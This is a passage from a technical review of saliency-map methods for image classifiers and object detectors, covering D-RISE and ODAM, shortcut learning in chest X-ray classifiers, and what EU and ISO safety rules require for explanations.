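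Despite this result, moving a map onto the object can make a network easier to attack. Suppose a linear classifier adds the evidence from the animal and the tag, and each has a value of 1 in a picture. The score is 2, the gradient is $(1,1)$ and the distance to the boundary is $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. A correction that makes the classifier ignore the tag leaves a score of 1, a gradient of $(1,0)$ and a distance of 1. The map now lies entirely on the animal, but an attacker needs a smaller change than before.

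The same correction makes the classifier more robust to distribution shift. If a tag is misleading and has a value of −1, the original score is 0, so the classifier can only guess, while the corrected score is still 1. Etmann's alignment compares the gradient with the whole image, including the tag, so it also fell from 1.41 to 1 in the example, even though the localisation score improved.

Better alignment may not protect a neural network against attacks. Training that acts on the saliency map changes the gradient at the training images, but the decision boundary may still be close to those images in another direction. A developer who needs protection against attacks has to test the corrected network by attacking it.

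### Does a better saliency method give a better correction?

None of these studies ranked saliency methods on a benchmark, used each of them to correct the same classifier and checked whether the ranking predicted the improvement. Elisha and colleagues came closest, by repeating their correction of ViT-B with four saliency methods and reporting accuracy:

| Saliency method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
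|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient Rollout | 26.4% | 46.9% |
| IIA | 26.9% | 47.6% |
| AttnLRP | 27.8% | 48.5% |

They chose AttnLRP because earlier work had found it stable and faithful, so its first place fits the idea that faithful methods give better corrections. A localisation benchmark would have favoured Grad-CAM, which had a higher box score than AttnLRP in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison on a similar transformer.

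The differences between saliency methods are also hard to trust. Elsewhere, the same paper reports the accuracy of ViT-B corrected with AttnLRP as both 24.1% and 26.1% on ImageNet-A, and as both 36.3% and 36.7% on ImageNet-R. These discrepancies are larger than the differences between saliency methods, and larger than the standard deviations across five repeated runs, which were 0.14 and 0.39 points.

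Other evidence suggests that map quality, as people usually judge it, may not matter much. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy often formed poor groups from clear heatmaps of the celebrities, while it formed good ones from rougher maps of the squares. SpRAy needs maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups, and none of the localisation scores measures this. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks on medical and other images to ignore everything outside an expert's mask. This often helped when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose maps moved furthest towards the mask didn't reliably improve the most.

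For a direct test, researchers could take several copies of a network with a planted fault and correct each copy with a different saliency method, keeping the masks and the training the same. They would then compare the copies' worst-group accuracy with the methods' benchmark scores, using enough test images in every group. They would also need a copy corrected without any saliency map, for example by background swapping, to find out whether the maps contribute anything.

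## Object detectors, medical images and safety assessments

Most of the benchmarks so far test saliency maps for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A camera system in a car has to find each pedestrian and cyclist separately, so it needs a detector, which draws a labeled box around each object it finds. Researchers developed saliency methods for detectors later than those for classifiers and have tested them less.

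### One map for each box

A detector starts with many proposals. Each one contains the corner coordinates of a box, a probability for every class and, in some designs, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The software then drops proposals that have low scores or nearly duplicate a higher-scoring one, and returns the few that remain as detections.

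A method built for classifiers explains a single number, such as the score for "person". Zhao and Chan (2023) show in *ODAM* that Grad-CAM applied to a detector highlights all the people in a photograph, whichever person's box the user asks about. Such a method also doesn't explain why the detector drew the box where it did. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, describe an umbrella whose box was too big because of the handle. The label was right, so a map of the class score might not have drawn attention to the handle.

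Detectors also use things outside an object's bounding box, so the box doesn't show what the detector relied on. When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the saliency maps for each class in MS COCO, they found high values above the boxes for sinks. The people who labelled the dataset had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned that a tap usually has a sink under it.

### How D-RISE works

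Petsiuk and colleagues adapted RISE, their earlier method for classifiers, and called the result D-RISE. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

1. Choose a detection to explain, with box $L_t$ and class probabilities $P_t$.
2. Make 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a 16 by 16 grid in which every cell is visible with probability ½. Enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it at random.
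3. Run the detector on each masked copy of the image.
4. Compare the chosen detection with every proposal for that copy, and use the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
5. Add up the masks, multiplied by their weights.

The similarity to a proposal with box $L_j$, class probabilities $P_j$ and objectness $O_j$ is

$$s = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

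The three factors measure how well the box, the label and the objectness survive the masking. Some detectors have no objectness score, in which case D-RISE leaves the last factor out. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any of them gives the mask a low weight. Here is a made-up example for a detected horse:

| Hidden by the mask | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
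| Grass | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Legs | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Head | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Hiding the legs doesn't change the label but shrinks the box. A method that explained only the label would therefore give the legs almost no importance, while D-RISE gives them a fair amount. However, the D-RISE map doesn't show that the legs mattered for the box's position and the head for the label.

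The chosen box doesn't have to come from the detector, so D-RISE can also produce maps for objects that the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the backpack's box highlighted the straps. The detector had apparently responded to the straps but lost the detection at a later stage.

*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a medical case in which separate maps for each box were useful. A detector drew two boxes on a scan with only one nodule. Of the methods the study compared, only D-RISE gave separate maps for the correct and incorrect boxes.

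Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on COCO photographs with the detector YOLOv3, using the same kinds of scores as for classifiers:

| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

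D-RISE scored best on every measure, though its lead over the plain gradient on deletion was tiny. The comparison was also uneven. The other two methods explained only the class score, but the deletion and insertion tests measured the change in the whole detection. They did so with the same similarity formula that D-RISE uses to weight its masks.

### ODAM and the retests

D-RISE takes about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, another common detector. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, because it uses gradients instead of thousands of masked images. It can also produce separate maps for the class score and for each edge of the box.

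Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a feature grid $A^k$, and so loses track of which object the gradient came from. ODAM keeps a separate weight for every position:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

Here $Y$ is the number to explain, such as the class score or the left edge of the box, $\Phi$ smooths the gradient over nearby positions, and $\circ$ multiplies the two grids position by position.

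In their own tests, Zhao and Chan found ODAM clearly better than D-RISE. But when Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) retested both in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, D-RISE scored higher than ODAM in the pointing game. The table gives scores against object outlines in COCO.

| Detector and study | Pointing game, D-RISE | Pointing game, ODAM | Energy-based, D-RISE | Energy-based, ODAM |
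|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (Zhao and Chan) | 0.680 | 0.826 | 0.120 | 0.571 |
| DETR (Yamauchi and colleagues) | 0.769 | 0.455 | 0.079 | 0.215 |

The choice of detector probably explains much of the reversal. FCOS combines features from several layers, including fairly detailed ones. DETR, a transformer, does not do this, so Zhao and Chan had to use its last and coarsest layer for ODAM. ODAM still gets a better energy-based score than D-RISE on both detectors, because D-RISE's random masks leave faint speckles all over the image.

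Yamauchi and colleagues also ran insertion tests on two detectors and two datasets. D-RISE beat ODAM in three of the four combinations and lost in the fourth. Their own method, VX-CODE, did best in most of the tests, but it had a large advantage because it builds a map by adding whichever patch of the image most increases the similarity score, which is almost exactly what the insertion test measures. For the deletion test, it builds a different map by removing patches, so its insertion and deletion scores don't come from the same map.

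In an earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied randomisation tests to gradient methods on three detectors. The results again depended heavily on the detector, more than on the saliency method, and maps for EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems whichever method produced them.

Faithfulness and localisation scores can also rank methods differently on the same detectors. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared D-RISE with two newer methods, D-CLOSE and G-CAME. G-CAME hit the object more often than D-CLOSE in the pointing game (96% against 88%) and was over a hundred times faster. But D-CLOSE scored much higher on faithfulness, measured as insertion minus deletion (0.86 against 0.55). A developer looking for shortcuts would probably prefer D-CLOSE, because a shortcut may lie outside the object.

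Training a detector to produce tidier maps involves a similar trade-off. Zhao and Chan added a term to the training objective that rewards separate maps for separate objects. In crowds, each map then spilled less onto neighbouring people, but the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7. They point out that a map confined to one object can't show that the detector used context.

### Planted markers for detectors

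None of these scores comes from images where the correct explanation is known. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 review, reports that the field relies mainly on COCO and PASCAL VOC, with insertion, deletion and the energy-based pointing game as metrics. The synthetic datasets that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 were for classifiers. Detectors appear to have no shared dataset comparable to FunnyBirds or the trojan benchmark. The nearest equivalents are two small experiments by teams testing their own methods.

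Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot on one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On ordinary test images, the detector's average precision was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, in relative terms, and other classes were unaffected. When they moved the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant that wasn't there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside the hydrant's box, the detector predicted a narrower box, a positional error that no classifier benchmark could have contained.

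The team showed examples instead of scoring the maps, and one example is ambiguous. When the dot was moved, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. The team attributed this error to the hydrant's bottle-like top in the paper's text, but to the dot in the figure caption. Rerunning the detector on that image without the dot would have helped settle the question.

Yamauchi and colleagues placed a square just outside the upper right corner of objects' bounding boxes in 70% of their training images, regardless of class. The detector learned to use both the square and the object. For an aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the square, while VX-CODE highlighted the square and parts of the aeroplane. Yamauchi and colleagues count omitting the aeroplane as a failure of D-RISE, and its map does describe the detector incompletely, but a developer looking for a shortcut would have found it with either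 map.

A proper benchmark would need several markers of different sizes, some affecting labels and others affecting positions. It would also need a clean detector to run on the same marked images, as in the watermark experiments. Rendered street scenes would suit this because the program that draws them already has the position of every object.

Other researchers build explanations into the detector instead of explaining it afterwards. *PIEDet* (2026) proposes a detector that compares parts of the image with learned examples as it makes its decision. It argues that the faithfulness of a map made afterwards is hard to guarantee. That claim is hard to dispute because there is no benchmark with known answers, but built-in explanations also need testing.

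### Pneumonia and the hospital

The best-known evidence from real use concerns classifiers of chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A classifier could therefore do well on a mixture of the two by recognising where an X-ray came from.

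They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The best network, which they trained on X-rays from both hospitals, reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The team then tested the suspected cause by drawing training sets from NIH and Mount Sinai that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from its own sources. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score on its own sources rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana.

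Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images. Saliency maps for that network often highlighted the corners of the X-ray and the small metal markers that technicians use to show left and right. These maps show how an image can reveal its source, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used the markers. The main evidence of the fault came from the test in Indiana and the controlled training sets, neither of which needed a saliency map. A table of pneumonia rates at each hospital would already have been a warning.

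### COVID-19 classifiers

Saliency maps played a larger part in work on COVID-19. In 2020, many teams reported that networks could recognise the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). Researchers usually took training images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources became a shortcut. The networks seemed accurate but failed when DeGrave's team tested them on images from new hospitals.

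The team knew from that failure that something was wrong, but not what. Their saliency maps often highlighted text and side markers near the edge of the image, well away from the lungs. They also used an image generator to change X-rays from one class to the other and looked at which features differed. The maps and the generated images gave them specific cues to investigate.

As in the watermark experiments, a map might highlight text in a corner even for a clean network. A map that misses the lungs may also just be a poor map, as the results of Saporta and colleagues suggest. The drop in performance at new hospitals and the generated images make the shortcut explanation much more convincing than the maps alone would.

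DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. This is the strongest argument for maps in this field. Suppose hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A classifier that recognises portable X-rays would pass the test at hospital after hospital, then fail on a very sick patient who had a standard X-ray. A map might reveal the problem if the machine leaves a visible label on the image. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should be a condition of clinical use.

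### Finding the same faults without maps

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes another way to find such faults, using networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists. It found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

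A saliency map would have worked poorly here, because sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, leaving no specific region to highlight. But the test detects only properties that someone has thought to build a network for. It also examines the dataset, so it shows that a shortcut is available but not that a particular classifier has learned it.

Developers can check the data before they train a classifier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, lists patient positioning and text annotations among the known shortcuts and notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. It provides free software that summarises a collection of X-rays and suggests which images to inspect by hand.

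In both X-ray studies, the maps were useful mainly for suggesting where in the images to look. The drop in accuracy at other hospitals would probably have revealed the faults without them, though identifying the metal markers or the text would have taken longer. A developer could have cropped the corners from test images and measured the change in accuracy, but only after suspecting the corners.

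Testing on data from another source remains the most important safeguard, but *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes that teams typically test on images from the same population as their training images. Delzer and Bender add that scarce data and varied equipment make it easier for one shortcut to dominate what a network learns.

### What safety rules ask for

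Someone who wants to sell a medical classifier or a car with a pedestrian detector may have to satisfy an assessor. The main European texts and the international specification for road vehicles don't require saliency maps that meet a minimum benchmark score, although laws and standards could in principle do so.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any ability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and override it. Under Article 15, the systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and backup or fail-safe plans can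 contribute to robustness.

None of the three articles mentions saliency maps or sets a test for them. A map could count as one of the interpretation tools in Article 14, but a provider could also meet the duty in other ways. An unfaithful map would hardly help anyone interpret the output correctly.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that a change to the Act moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Articles 13 to 15 don't directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves most of the detail to the laws for those sectors.

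In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers aren't legally bound by it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Under the specification, a manufacturer must give a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from the AI's errors is acceptably low. It doesn't prescribe a saliency method or a pass mark for saliency maps. A manufacturer could offer maps as evidence, for example, that a detector recognises pedestrians away from zebra crossings, but testing the detector on photographs of such pedestrians would show this more directly.

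The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for the most. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for end users such as pilots. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and choose a method that meets the need. They should also ensure that explanations for end users are valid, which is the closest thing to a requirement for faithfulness. But the paper doesn't name a dataset or score for showing validity, so the applicant and the assessor have to agree on one. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the paper is guidance, not law.

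A developer can therefore show an assessor a persuasive saliency map without having to show that the method would have revealed a fault. The assessor can still ask for that evidence, but for an object detector the developer would currently have to produce it from scratch, by planting a marker as Petsiuk and colleagues did.

### A better network and a safer system

A correction that makes a network more accurate doesn't necessarily prevent many accidents. Suppose a car's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. It then misses 0.95% + 1% = 1.95% of pedestrians overall. If the developer corrects a shortcut the network relies on and this halves the misses in clear weather, the total falls to about 1.5%. If the car instead hands control to the driver in fog, the original detector misses 1% of the pedestrians it still has to detect.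 Whether that makes the whole system safer depends on how well drivers see in fog and how much warning they get.

A second sensor can also catch what the camera misses, if the two don't fail together. A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the network's answer plays the same role in a hospital. A radiologist who sees the answer first, with a convincing heatmap, is a weaker safeguard. In the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, people accepted more labels when they had an explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions the danger of over-relying on a system's output, which it calls automation bias, and also mentions interpretation tools.

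Conditions also change after an assessment. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start to treat different patients, and a shortcut that was harmless on the day of approval may start causing errors. Monitoring accuracy at each site would reveal these errors, as long as someone later checks the network's answers against confirmed diagnoses. Saliency maps could then help to investigate the drop in accuracy. D-RISE is far too slow to warn anyone in a moving car. ODAM would be fast enough, but someone would first have to show that an unusual map predicts an error.
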